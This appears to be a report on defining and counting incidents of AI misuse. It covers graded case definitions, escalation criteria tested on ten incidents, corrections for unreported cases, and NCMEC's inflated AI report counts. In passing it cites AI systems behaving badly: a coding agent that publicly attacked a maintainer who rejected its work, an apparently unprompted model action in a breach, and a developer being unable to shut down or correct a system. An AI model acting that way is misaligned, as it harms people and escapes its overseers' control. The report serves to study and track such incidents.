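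A case definition that starts too narrow can miss many cases, as happened with COVID-19 in China. China issued seven versions of its definition between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The first required a link to Wuhan or its wet markets, four clinical signs and full genome sequencing of the virus. Later versions accepted a simpler laboratory test and links to other affected areas. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimates that three of the revisions raised the share of infections that officials counted by factors of 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2, or more than 80-fold in all. Anyone who ignored the revisions would have overestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. The paper also estimates that if the fifth version had applied from the start, with enough tests, China would have counted about 232,000 cases by 20 February (with a plausible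 range of 161,000 to 359,000) instead of 55,508.

Some of that increase probably came from the supply of tests. For Wuhan alone, *Estimating effects of intervention measures on COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan* estimates that 11% of new infections were documented in mid-January, 28% after more test kits arrived and 49% after officials broadened the criteria. These estimates are very uncertain (the last could be anywhere from 7% to 79%), but they suggest that more tests and broader criteria each added documented cases. New monitors and broader definitions will often have the same effect on counts of AI misuse, and both could easily be introduced in the same month.

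Countries also chose different criteria for COVID-19 cases. Of the 25 countries with the most reported cases, 92% departed from WHO's definitions and 36% had no "probable" grade, according to *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries*.

### A graded definition for AI-assisted intrusion

A definition of AI-assisted computer intrusion has to cover three separate facts: that someone entered a system without permission or tried to, that a person meant to do it, and that an AI model helped. The evidence for each fact comes from different sources, so it makes sense to grade each one separately. One possible definition follows.

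| | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: unauthorised entry, or an attempt | An alert or complaint that nobody has explained | Logs show an unexplained login or transfer of files | Forensic investigators trace the entry or the failed attempt |
| Intent: a person ordered it | No known security test, accident or unprompted model action explains it | A ransom demand, or stolen data offered for sale | Recovered instructions or a court finding show who ordered it |
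| AI contribution: a model gave material help | The pace of the attack or comments in the code suggest a model | The malware contains a key to an AI service, or the attacker's unusual tools match a confirmed case | A company's logs or files from the attacker's computer match steps of the attack |

An event's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If investigators have traced a break-in and found a ransom demand, but only the style of the code points to AI, the event is a suspected case of AI-assisted intrusion. As on the cruise ship, a link to a confirmed case can make an event probable. Once company logs show that a gang used a model in two break-ins, other break-ins with the same unusual tools become probable cases without anyone having to search more logs.

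Failed attempts count as cases, so analysts should record how far the attacker got separately from how well the incident is documented. Otherwise a failed attempt could look more serious than a disaster just because it was better documented.

On 20 July, an analyst using this definition would have graded the Hugging Face breach as confirmed for harm, at least probable for AI contribution and suspected for intent, making it a suspected case overall. After OpenAI's statement the next day, the analyst would have moved it to a separate list of unprompted actions. The record would have been kept, and nobody would have had to guess at intent before the statement.

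### The same thousand events under two definitions

Suppose investigators receive 1,000 candidate events in a hypothetical year, of which 100 are truly AI-assisted intrusions. A broad definition counts every event that is at least suspected of meeting all three criteria, while a narrow one counts only those confirmed to meet them all.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| True cases counted | 90 | 30 |
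| False cases counted | 210 | 3 |
| Total counted | 300 | 33 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 91% |

If each counted event takes ten hours to investigate, the broad definition requires 3,000 hours and the narrow one 330. With the additional 2,670 hours, investigators find 60 more true cases, at about 45 hours each. Those cases may be worth little if they all involve a familiar technique, but even one example of a new technique could justify the whole year's effort.

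The broad definition is much better at catching new techniques. If five attackers try a new technique, the narrow definition will miss all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), while the broad one will almost never miss them all. An analyst who wants three recorded examples before looking for a pattern would wait for about ten true cases under the narrow definition and three or four under the broad one. The real gap is probably larger, because investigators find it harder to confirm a technique they have never seen.

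The narrow definition, however, measures trends more accurately. Suppose true cases double to 200 while the number of false ones stays the same. The broad count rises from 300 to 390, or only 30%, because the 210 false cases dilute the change. The narrow count rises from 33 to 63, or 91%, which is close to the true increase of 100%.

Grading cases lets an agency use both a broad and a narrow definition. It can investigate all 300 events for early warning and publish the 33 confirmed ones as its trend, listing the other 267 as suspected or probable. It should also keep the underlying facts about each event. When the criteria change, analysts can apply the old and new versions to the same records and see how much of a rise comes from the revision. Reclassifying old cases this way is far easier with stored descriptions of intrusions than with patients whom nobody tested at the time.

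### How much the AI must have mattered

The AI criterion is the hardest to apply because it requires deciding both whether AI was involved and to what degree. Three thresholds are in common use, and they give quite different results.

| What the intruder did | Any use | Material help | Would not have happened without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note | Yes | No | No |
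| Could write the attack code unaided, but had a model do it in an afternoon instead of a week | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Could not program, and had an agent carry out the break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Any use* is the easiest threshold to establish when a company has logs. The AI Incident Database uses a similar one, requiring only that an AI system be "implicated". But as more criminals use chatbots for routine work, the count of such cases will approach the total number of intrusions, as it did in Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for financial firms.

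The strictest threshold, that the event *would not have happened without AI*, is closest to what most people mean by a cause. It requires knowledge of what the attacker would otherwise have done. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, class this among the facts about an incident that may be unattainable, even where reporting is compulsory. The threshold also leaves out skilled attackers who use AI to do more of what they already did. Suppose a gang broke into five companies a year by hand and now breaks into 20 with an agent. It could have managed any one of the 20 without AI, so an investigator who takes them one at a time might exclude them all. Yet 15 of the 20 would not have happened:

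share due to AI = (20 − 5) / 20 = 75%

The question is therefore easier to answer for a group of events than for a single one, provided there is a credible baseline, which requires data on intrusions in which AI played no part. CDC warns investigators never to include the exposure they are studying in the case definition. If they suspect that the west wing of a building is making people ill, they should count illness throughout the building, then compare the wings. An agency that records only AI-assisted intrusions makes the same mistake, because it has nothing to compare them with. It should define an intrusion without mentioning AI and record AI's contribution to each one separately.

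*Material help* is the best working threshold for individual cases, but "material" needs a test that two investigators would apply in the same way. One possible test is that the attacker used the model's output in the attack, and the output either supplied a skill the attacker lacked or saved at least a day of work. A day is arbitrary, and investigators will sometimes have to guess at an attacker's skill. They can partly make up for this by recording what the model did (wrote text, wrote code, chose targets, ran commands) and how sure they are, so that someone who prefers another threshold can recount the cases. Some entries in the AI Incident Database already label technical causes as "known" or "potential".

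Reporting forms don't yet make this easy. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters using the OECD's framework state whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, while those using the European Commission's draft template describe what went wrong with the system. In a case of misuse, it's possible that nothing went wrong with the system.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Few people have tried such criteria on real events. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, wrote a set of rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten incidents. Each incident ends in one of three ways. It may be escalated, which mobilises several countries, sent out as an alert, which provides information or support, or discarded. The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

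1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the system in scope, or does an exclusion such as military use apply?
3. Does the event meet an immediate trigger? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system.
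4. Is the event part of a pattern? If so, the assessor judges the combined harm.
5. Does harm of a recognised type reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does the spread of harm across borders require international coordination?
7. Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

An incident that fails either of the first two is discarded. A near miss under the last leads to an alert.

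| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalated |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without their consent | Escalated |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalated |
| Russian military intelligence funded a campaign of AI-generated fake news | Escalated |
| A pro-Kremlin network, Pravda, planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalated |
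| Researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discarded |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discarded |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discarded |

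The ricin plot is the most instructive result for surveillance design. The researchers discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused, a qualified doctor, already knew some toxicology. If investigators had found that a model gave expert-level help, the same plot would have met an immediate trigger and received the highest response instead of the lowest. Discarding it also seems inconsistent with the first criterion, under which assessors should keep a case provisionally and look for more evidence when they have low confidence about AI's role. In a graded system, the plot would have stayed on file as a suspected case, and someone would have been assigned to ask AI companies to search their logs.

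The military case has a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues say they propose no excluded domains, yet they discarded this incident under a military exclusion. They suggest such cases might at least be recorded or referred elsewhere.

Intent plays no part in any of the decisions. The researchers considered 27 possible factors and rejected intent because officials can rarely determine it at the start, and because countries must notify WHO of certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. That is reasonable for an emergency response, but a surveillance system for misuse needs to record intent eventually because the remedy depends on it. The researchers also rejected novelty as a separate factor, although it may be the most useful one for early detection.

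The exercise is better evidence of gaps in existing rules than of the new rules' accuracy. The team wrote the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent verdict on which incidents deserved escalation. It acknowledges that other assessors might reach different conclusions. All ten incidents were striking enough to attract attention, so they can't show how many trivial events the criteria would escalate. The number could be large, because the sixth criterion, read literally, covers any confirmed harm in two or more countries, including a scam with one victim in France and one in Belgium.

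### Triggers before harm

Gomez and colleagues identified four features of existing rules that cause officials to miss incidents. The most serious is a requirement that harm has already occurred. A developer may discover that someone has copied its model's weights but never learn what the thief does with them, and by the time the harm is public, it is too late to prevent it.

The proposed remedy is the third criterion's short list of immediate triggers, which the researchers would reserve for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping how each kind of incident unfolds and who can observe each stage, so that a rule relies on something the reporter can see.

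This remedy works best for stolen weights, because a theft is a definite event and should be rare. Help with weapons is harder to judge, because two careful reviewers of cases like Anthropic's biology ones could easily disagree about whether the model had given expert-level help. Waiting for an attack would be worse, but regulators should expect some false alarms.

The list of triggers also omits hacking and fraud. Nor does it cover the school shooting, which Gomez and colleagues cite as an example of what a harm requirement can miss. OpenAI had closed the user's account over violent content but judged the risk to be below its threshold for telling the police. The case fails the framework's first step because AI did not help to cause the shooting. A rule that included it would have to cover threats that users reveal to a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot helps them. For intrusions, a sensible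 trigger would be the first time an agent breaks into a system without step-by-step direction, however small the damage.

A related weakness is relying on legal terms that nobody can apply quickly, such as the EU's category of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. To use it, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each one and work out how a breach would appear in its logs. The researchers want regulators to agree on measurable substitutes in advance and test them on real incidents. EU rules for financial firms already use measurable thresholds for computer failures, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

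Scoring harms numerically makes decisions faster, but it gives more weight to harms that are easy to count. The severity scale in the test had no good measure of humiliation or psychological distress. It also gave sexual images of children and adults the same severity, although children appeared in nearly 10% of the Grok material that one group of investigators recovered. Gomez and colleagues would raise the severity when victims belong to a vulnerable group.

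### One incident or many

Rules that assess events one at a time miss harm that accumulates. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 sexual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions together would rate 4 or 5.

They would therefore group events that share a cause and occur close together in time. Events with a technical link, such as the same model or dataset, must fall within about 30 days of each other. The limit is 60 days for events in a shared setting, such as the same kind of companion chatbot, and 90 days for similar behaviour across different models, because those patterns take longer to notice.

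Grouping incidents is essential for early detection, since the first few cases of a new misuse may each look trivial. But public reports often arrive months late, so analysts should measure the time between events rather than between reports. The categories could also be too broad. Almost any two scams written by chatbots use the same capability, persuasion, and if that were enough to link them, the combined harm would always be severe. For misuse, a shared offender, tool or unusual method is a better reason to group events.

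The Grok case does not settle whether grouping works. Gomez and colleagues say in one passage that the combined severity of the images caused the escalation, but in another that the images never reached level 4 and that the spread across borders was decisive. If the second account is right, the incident would have been escalated without the severity test.

Even perfect data from AI companies would leave some patterns undetected. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaign, which produced no signal in any developer's systems.

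Incidents can't be grouped until someone decides where each one begins and ends. Paeth and colleagues describe disinformation campaigns that run for years, change over time and cross many borders. Editors can record a single fake video when there is enough reporting on it, but journalists often merge these episodes into a larger story and leave out the details that would separate them. The OECD defines an incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events", so a whole campaign can count as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's template includes an end date without specifying whether this means the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped.

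Repeats raise a similar problem. The AI Incident Database's editors proposed a category of "variants" for events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. This works for a faulty product that fails many people in the same way, but less well for misuse, because an offender who switches to another company's model is no longer using the same system, even if nothing else changes. One example of the confusion is entry 968, which appears in the ten test incidents both as part of the Russian fake-news campaign and as the separate case of planted training data.

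The simplest solution is to store several counts. Suppose one person uses an AI agent to attack 12 companies over five weeks and gets into three. That is one campaign, 12 attempts and three breaches. Police looking for offenders need the number of campaigns, a developer measuring its safeguards needs the number of attempts, and an insurer needs the number of breaches. A newspaper that compares one database's count of campaigns with another's count of breaches will mislead its readers.

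### Tolerance levels for continuing harms

Some harms have no beginning or end that anyone could report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and published similar estimates for other risks. Officials following rules built around single events would either treat such a harm as a permanent emergency or ignore it. Established kinds of misuse, such as romance scams, present much the same problem.

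Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy modelled on banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, measure those harms continuously, and then decide how large a rise should trigger a report. Without agreed levels, each company in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

The approach is sound for common misuse, but the choice of baseline matters. If a company compares each month only with the one before and tolerates rises of up to 5%, scams could double in 15 months without setting off an alarm. A fixed baseline avoids this, as long as the company also adjusts for growth in use. Tolerance levels can't help detect the first cases of a new kind of misuse, because there is no normal level to exceed. The researchers say that recorded AI incidents are still too few for reliable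 baselines.

### A trial of broad and narrow definitions

The dispute over how broadly to define a case is mostly about how much sooner a broad definition finds new techniques and how many hours it wastes. Nobody has measured either, but a trial could. An AI company, an insurer and a firm that investigates breaches would pool about 1,000 suspected intrusions. Separate teams would apply the broad, narrow and graded definitions, seeing only the evidence available on the day each report arrived. A year later, an independent panel with access to company logs and forensic reports would decide which events were true cases. The panel would have to include a random sample of the events that every team rejected, to learn what all the definitions had missed.

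With about 100 true cases, the trial could estimate each definition's sensitivity to within roughly ten percentage points. Two teams should apply each definition independently to test whether they agree on what it covers. Paeth and colleagues report that repeatedly revising one scheme for classifying harm reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it. Some events would remain undecided, especially where the attacker ran a model privately, so the organisers should publish the results both with and without those events counted as cases.

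Speed would be harder to measure. If only four new techniques appeared during the year, luck could easily explain a difference of a few weeks between definitions. The organisers could add archived cases from earlier years, releasing the evidence to the teams in the order it originally arrived. If the broad definition helped teams find new techniques months earlier, its false alarms would probably be worth accepting. If the gap were only a few days, the narrow definition would be the better choice, and investigators could use the hours saved to confirm more cases.

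## Whether counts can be corrected for unreported cases

Even with a good case definition, analysts can classify only the events that somebody reports. Statisticians have several ways to estimate how many go unreported, but each depends on outside information, such as what share of victims complain or how late reports arrive, and that information is scarce for AI misuse.

### Dividing by the reporting rate

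The simplest correction is a multiplier:

estimated cases = reports / reporting probability

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on deepfake investment scams in the United States. They began with complaints to the FBI about "pig butchering", a fraud in which a scammer wins a victim's trust before proposing a cryptocurrency investment. The FBI, which associates this fraud with AI-generated media, received about 42,000 such complaints in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. The researchers based the reporting probability on an estimate that 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation.

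| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 42,000 | 62,000 | × 1.48 |
| Victims, if 4.8% complain in both years | 875,000 | 1,292,000 | × 1.48 |
| Victims, if the share complaining rises from 4.8% to 7.2% | 875,000 | 861,000 | × 0.98 |

(The researchers rounded the multiplier to 20, so their totals are slightly lower.) If the share of victims who complain stays at 4.8%, it doesn't affect the trend. But if it rose to 7.2%, that alone would explain the whole increase in complaints, and the number of victims would have fallen slightly. A few well-publicised cases or an easier complaint form might be enough to cause that rise.

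*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) derives the 4.8% from surveys in 2005, 2011 and 2017, all before convincing deepfakes were widely available. The surveys also covered mass-market fraud in general, where many losses are small. The average loss in the 2024 complaints was about $138,000, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain. If one in ten did, the estimates would fall to 420,000 and 620,000. But the 4.8% includes complaints to any agency, so the share who complain to the FBI could be lower.

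A multiplier also cannot show which scams used AI. According to the FBI's annual report for 2025, the first with a section on AI in cybercrime, about 4,400 of the year's 73,000 investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI. Dividing 4,400 by 4.8% gives 92,000 victims, a fourteenth of the estimate in the table. That figure leaves out victims who did not recognise a deepfake, but the table's estimate also counts people whose scammer never used one.

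Reporting rates can change far more than in this example. US platforms report online child abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and in 2024 a new law required them to report child sex trafficking as well. According to *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026), platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase NCMEC attributes to the law. An analyst who kept using a 2023 multiplier would have concluded that trafficking had grown more than twelvefold.

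### Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture estimates the reporting probability from the data, without relying on an old survey. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

For misuse, two lists of cases take the place of the two catches. Say the police in one city know of 40 voice-clone frauds, the banks know of 30, and 12 cases are on both lists. That makes 58 different cases. The police have 12 of the banks' 30 cases, or 40%. If they also have 40% of all cases, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. The Chapman estimator is a version of this calculation that works better with small numbers:

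estimated cases = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared cases. The example gives 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97, so about 39 frauds are on neither list. The usual formula for the estimator's standard error is:

standard error = √[(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))]

This comes to about 16, so the true total is probably between 65 and 129.

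The method assumes that being on one list makes a case neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That is a poor assumption for the two main public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, because both rely mostly on news reports. Suppose the city had 200 frauds and the press covered 50, of which one database picked up 40 and the other 30. The databases would share about 24 cases, and the formula would give a total of about 50, which is a good estimate of the number of frauds in the news but only a quarter of the true number.

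Lists from different kinds of sources, such as banks' fraud claims and AI companies' banned accounts, would be more independent. With three or more lists, analysts can also estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other. But the estimate still leaves out cases that no list could have caught. If a fraudster runs a model on their own computer and the victims never realise that the voice was fake, the case cannot appear on any list of AI-enabled fraud. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, though often a more useful one than the 58 known cases.

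Even that minimum depends on accurate matching. If analysts fail to recognise four of the 12 shared cases, perhaps because the banks removed customers' names, the estimate rises from 97 to 140. Matching errors matter more when the lists are short. With lists of four and three cases, the estimate is about 6 if they share two cases, 9 if they share one and 19 if they share none. In the early months of a new misuse, one matching error could therefore double or halve the estimate.

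### Correcting for late reports

The most recent months in a database always look quiet, because many reports on them have yet to arrive. Nowcasting corrects for this with the pattern of past delays:

estimated events = reports so far / share of reports that usually arrive by this point

In the invented example below, an analyst looks at the data at the end of December.

| Month of event | Reports so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated events |
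|---|---|---|---|
| September | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| October | 18 | 90% | 20 |
| November | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| December | 4 | 20% | 20 |

Misuse appears to have collapsed in the raw counts, but the corrected counts show no change. The corrected December figure is fragile, however, because each report adds five estimated events, so two more or two fewer reports would move the estimate to 30 or 10. If journalists became faster and 40% of reports arrived within the month, the database would hold eight December reports and the analyst would wrongly conclude that misuse had doubled.

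Abraham and colleagues applied this method to deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database. Half of the incidents since 2021 entered the database within a day of happening, and 97.7% within four months, so the correction scaled up the counts for the last four months, by a factor of up to five for the latest month.

Those short delays come from a period when deepfakes were already famous. Incidents from before 2019 often entered the database years late, because contributors discovered them in retrospect. A new kind of misuse will probably also have long delays while few people are looking for it and short ones afterwards. Nobody can measure its delays in advance, and using delays from a familiar misuse would make the correction too small in the months when it matters most. Nowcasting also corrects only for reports that eventually arrive. If a victim never tells anyone, the case is missing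 from both the count and the delay pattern.

### Choosing a measure of exposure

Even with an accurate count of victims, analysts need a figure for exposure to calculate a rate. Nobody records how many people scammers approach, so analysts use a proxy, something measurable that they expect to rise and fall with exposure.

The choice of proxy can decide the result. For the investment scams, one option is the number of US adults who use the internet. That number has stayed at about 249 million since 2023, so complaints per person rise by a factor of 1.48, the same as the raw count. Another option is a security-industry figure quoted by Mengesha and colleagues, a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres from 2024 to 2025. If investment scammers' attempts also grew 14-fold, complaints per attempt fell by almost 90%. The population figure doesn't measure scammers' activity, and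 the industry figure measures a different kind of fraud. The researchers thought attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but they declined to classify the trend.

### Six phases, tested on self-driving cars

The most ambitious attempt to combine these corrections is the study by Abraham and colleagues. Instead of estimating an exact rate, they try to identify which of six phases a harm has reached:

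1. *No Evidenced Occurrence*: nobody has recorded a case.
2. *Rare Occurrence*: cases appear sporadically, at a very low rate.
3. *Rapid Expansion and Unmitigated*: cases grow faster than use of the technology.
4. *Endemic and Unmitigated*: the rate settles at a high level.
5. *Endemic and Mitigated*: cases continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. *Rare and Mitigated*: cases are infrequent and mild.

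The phases are meant to guide policy. Officials might only keep watch during the first two, for example, and send investigators during the third.

To find the phase, the researchers first correct the monthly counts for late reports. They then adjust for exposure and for media attention, which they measure with Google searches. Finally, they use software to find points where the level of the series shifts, and they assign a phase to each month using simple rules based on how far it is above or below average and whether the trend is rising.

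These rules separate "mitigated" from "unmitigated" only by the size of the number and use no evidence about safeguards. The results also depend on the cut-off. For self-driving cars, raising it to half a standard deviation above average moved 26 of 128 months from "unmitigated" to "mitigated".

Self-driving cars make a good test because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared these compulsory reports with the AI Incident Database, starting in January 2019. (They count 85 months of overlap, although the dates they give span only 74.)

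The two records had little in common. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting the database by two months to allow for late news raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier for the language-model sorter, was therefore close to zero:

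kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this failure was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, and the rules put every such month in the first phase. California had collisions throughout, so its record was never in that phase. The two records agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, which is better but still poor.

A news-based count can move in the wrong direction. The robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the average level of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was higher in the following six months than in the previous six, which the researchers attribute to a surge of press coverage.

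The test was harsh in some ways. California's record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so the database might do better at tracking serious crashes. The researchers also had mileage figures for only four years, so they could not adjust many of the counts for exposure. But self-driving cars are unusually easy to track, with a few known companies and obvious accidents, so records of AI misuse are unlikely to do better.

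### GitHub stars and the deepfake series

Abraham and colleagues then applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, for which no compulsory record exists. They used GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark software projects on the code-sharing site, as a proxy for exposure. They added up the stars for eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months to account for tools becoming obsolete.

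Next, they fitted a model that predicts each month's incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. What they call excess risk is the gap between the actual and predicted counts:

excess risk = ln(actual incidents) − ln(predicted incidents)

The software detected that this gap shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the adjusted series seemed to show the change about a year earlier. The researchers concluded that deepfakes had gone from dormant to endemic in a single step and had not receded since.

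The evidence for a one-year lead is weak, though such a lead would be extremely valuable to a surveillance system. In the paper's own checks, the date of the break depends on the settings. The break falls in February 2022 if stars lose half their weight every six or 12 months, and in September 2021 if they do so every 24 months. When the software divides the series more finely, the clearly elevated period begins in January 2023, when the raw counts were also rising. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix says that Roop set off an explosion of deepfakes in 2023, which is too late to explain the break.

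The early data are also very sparse. Incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before March 2022, so most months had none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the low baseline depends on the value the researchers substituted for the zeros. Sparse data also undermine their reported finding that a TikTok policy change in August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. That finding is based on the three months before and after the change, and at those rates the six months would contain only one or two incidents.

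GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. Someone can star a project without running it, while a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate with a phone app has probably never visited GitHub. A scandal in the news may bring a project new stars, so the index partly measures publicity, which the model already adjusts for. Varying how quickly stars lose weight in the index doesn't test whether they reflect use.

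The last eight months of the series, February to September 2025, show how the adjustment can go wrong. The database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period. Because stars had also multiplied, the adjusted risk was close to its historical average, and under the finer division the rules labelled these months "Rare Mitigated". Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that stars may simply have grown faster than incidents. Payments to face-swapping services or visits to their websites would be better proxies, and a count of the fake callers that banks detect would be better still.

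### Asking experts instead

After these results, Abraham and colleagues concluded that software should not assign phases by itself. They recommended that a panel of experts declare the phases, much as health officials declare the stages of an epidemic, with the statistics as one input. In their own reading of the self-driving incidents, they set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and concentrated on California. They found three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023.

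This is a sensible account of the industry, but it doesn't show that panels work. No panel met, and the people who did the reading had also analysed California's collision records. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and that changes in incidents therefore mostly reflect miles driven. As they admit, this method finds changes in deployment rather than in risk. The assumption would be even less reliable for misuse, since fraudsters try to make their scams more effective.

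Experts could still catch errors that software misses. Anyone who knew when Roop became popular would have questioned the March 2022 explanation. A fair test would give several panels the news reports on a harm that has a trustworthy official record, hide that record, and ask each panel to name the phase for each month. If their kappa were 0.5 rather than 0.06, relying on panels for harms without an official record would be reasonable.

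The public already treats informal judgements as findings. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### One company's million reports

Multipliers, capture-recapture and nowcasting all raise the count, on the assumption that the reports are genuine but too few. In 2025, a single company's reports caused an overcount instead.

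According to its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, NCMEC received 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and none of these contained information that investigators could act on, according to the same page.

Amazon's reports came from scanning public web data for known abuse images before using the data to train its models, not from finding images that people had made with AI. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that it had reported 1,098,047 possible matches and that human reviewers had since found 99.6% of them to be false. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

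Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the error lasted so long partly because the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, but also for real images found in training data and for users' written requests. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material was spreading fast. Bloomberg's reporters did not establish what Amazon's reports were until January 2026.

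The NCMEC executive in charge of the reporting system called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" and said the company had given almost no information about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false matches only that month.

The 2025 total depends heavily on which reports an analyst includes.

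| Reports included | 2025 |
|---|---|
| All with a link to generative AI | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon AI Services | about 400,000 |
| Users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material | more than 182,000 |
| Users who made or possessed it, leaving out attempts | more than 7,000 |

The standard corrections would have made the error worse, because they ignore false reports:

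reports = true cases × reporting probability + false reports

An analyst who assumed that companies report 10% of cases would have multiplied Amazon's million false matches into ten million imaginary crimes.

Excluding Amazon's reports from 2025 alone may understate the growth in reports from everyone else. The remaining 400,000 or so reports are about six times the 2024 total, but that total may include up to 30,759 from the same Amazon unit. If it includes them all, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. Some of that increase probably reflects more abuse, but more than 133,000 of the 2025 reports were too vague for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI.

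Companies also fail to label material that is AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, but the companies that sent the reports had marked just over 11,000. Over-reporting by one company and under-labelling by many don't cancel out, because they affect different cases.

A simple precaution is to recalculate the trend with each large reporter left out in turn. If the rise disappears without one company, someone should call that company before publishing. This check matters because reporting is concentrated. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, five companies sent more than 75% of the reports NCMEC received that year, counting every kind of child exploitation.

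### What surveys and audits could settle

A regular survey of victims would show whether the share who complain has changed, which is the main uncertainty about the investment scams. The obvious design, asking victims whether they complained, would need a very large sample. At the rates estimated above, about one US adult in 200 was a victim in 2025, so a survey of 50,000 adults would find about 250 victims, only 12 of whom would have complained.

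It is better to use the survey to count victims and take the number of complaints from the FBI's records. For 2024, the survey would find about 170 victims. For 2025, it would find about 250 if the reporting rate had stayed at 4.8%, but only about 170 if the rate had risen to 7.2%. The normal margin of error would be about 30 victims either way, so the survey could tell the two explanations apart. Dividing complaints by the estimated number of victims would also give a new reporting rate every year to replace the one from the old surveys.

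False answers would be the main difficulty. If one respondent in 500 wrongly claimed to have been a victim, perhaps by misremembering the year, these claims would add 100 cases to each survey and make a 1.5-fold rise look like a 1.3-fold rise. Interviewers would need to ask for details and check some of them. Most victims also could not say whether the person on a video call was real.

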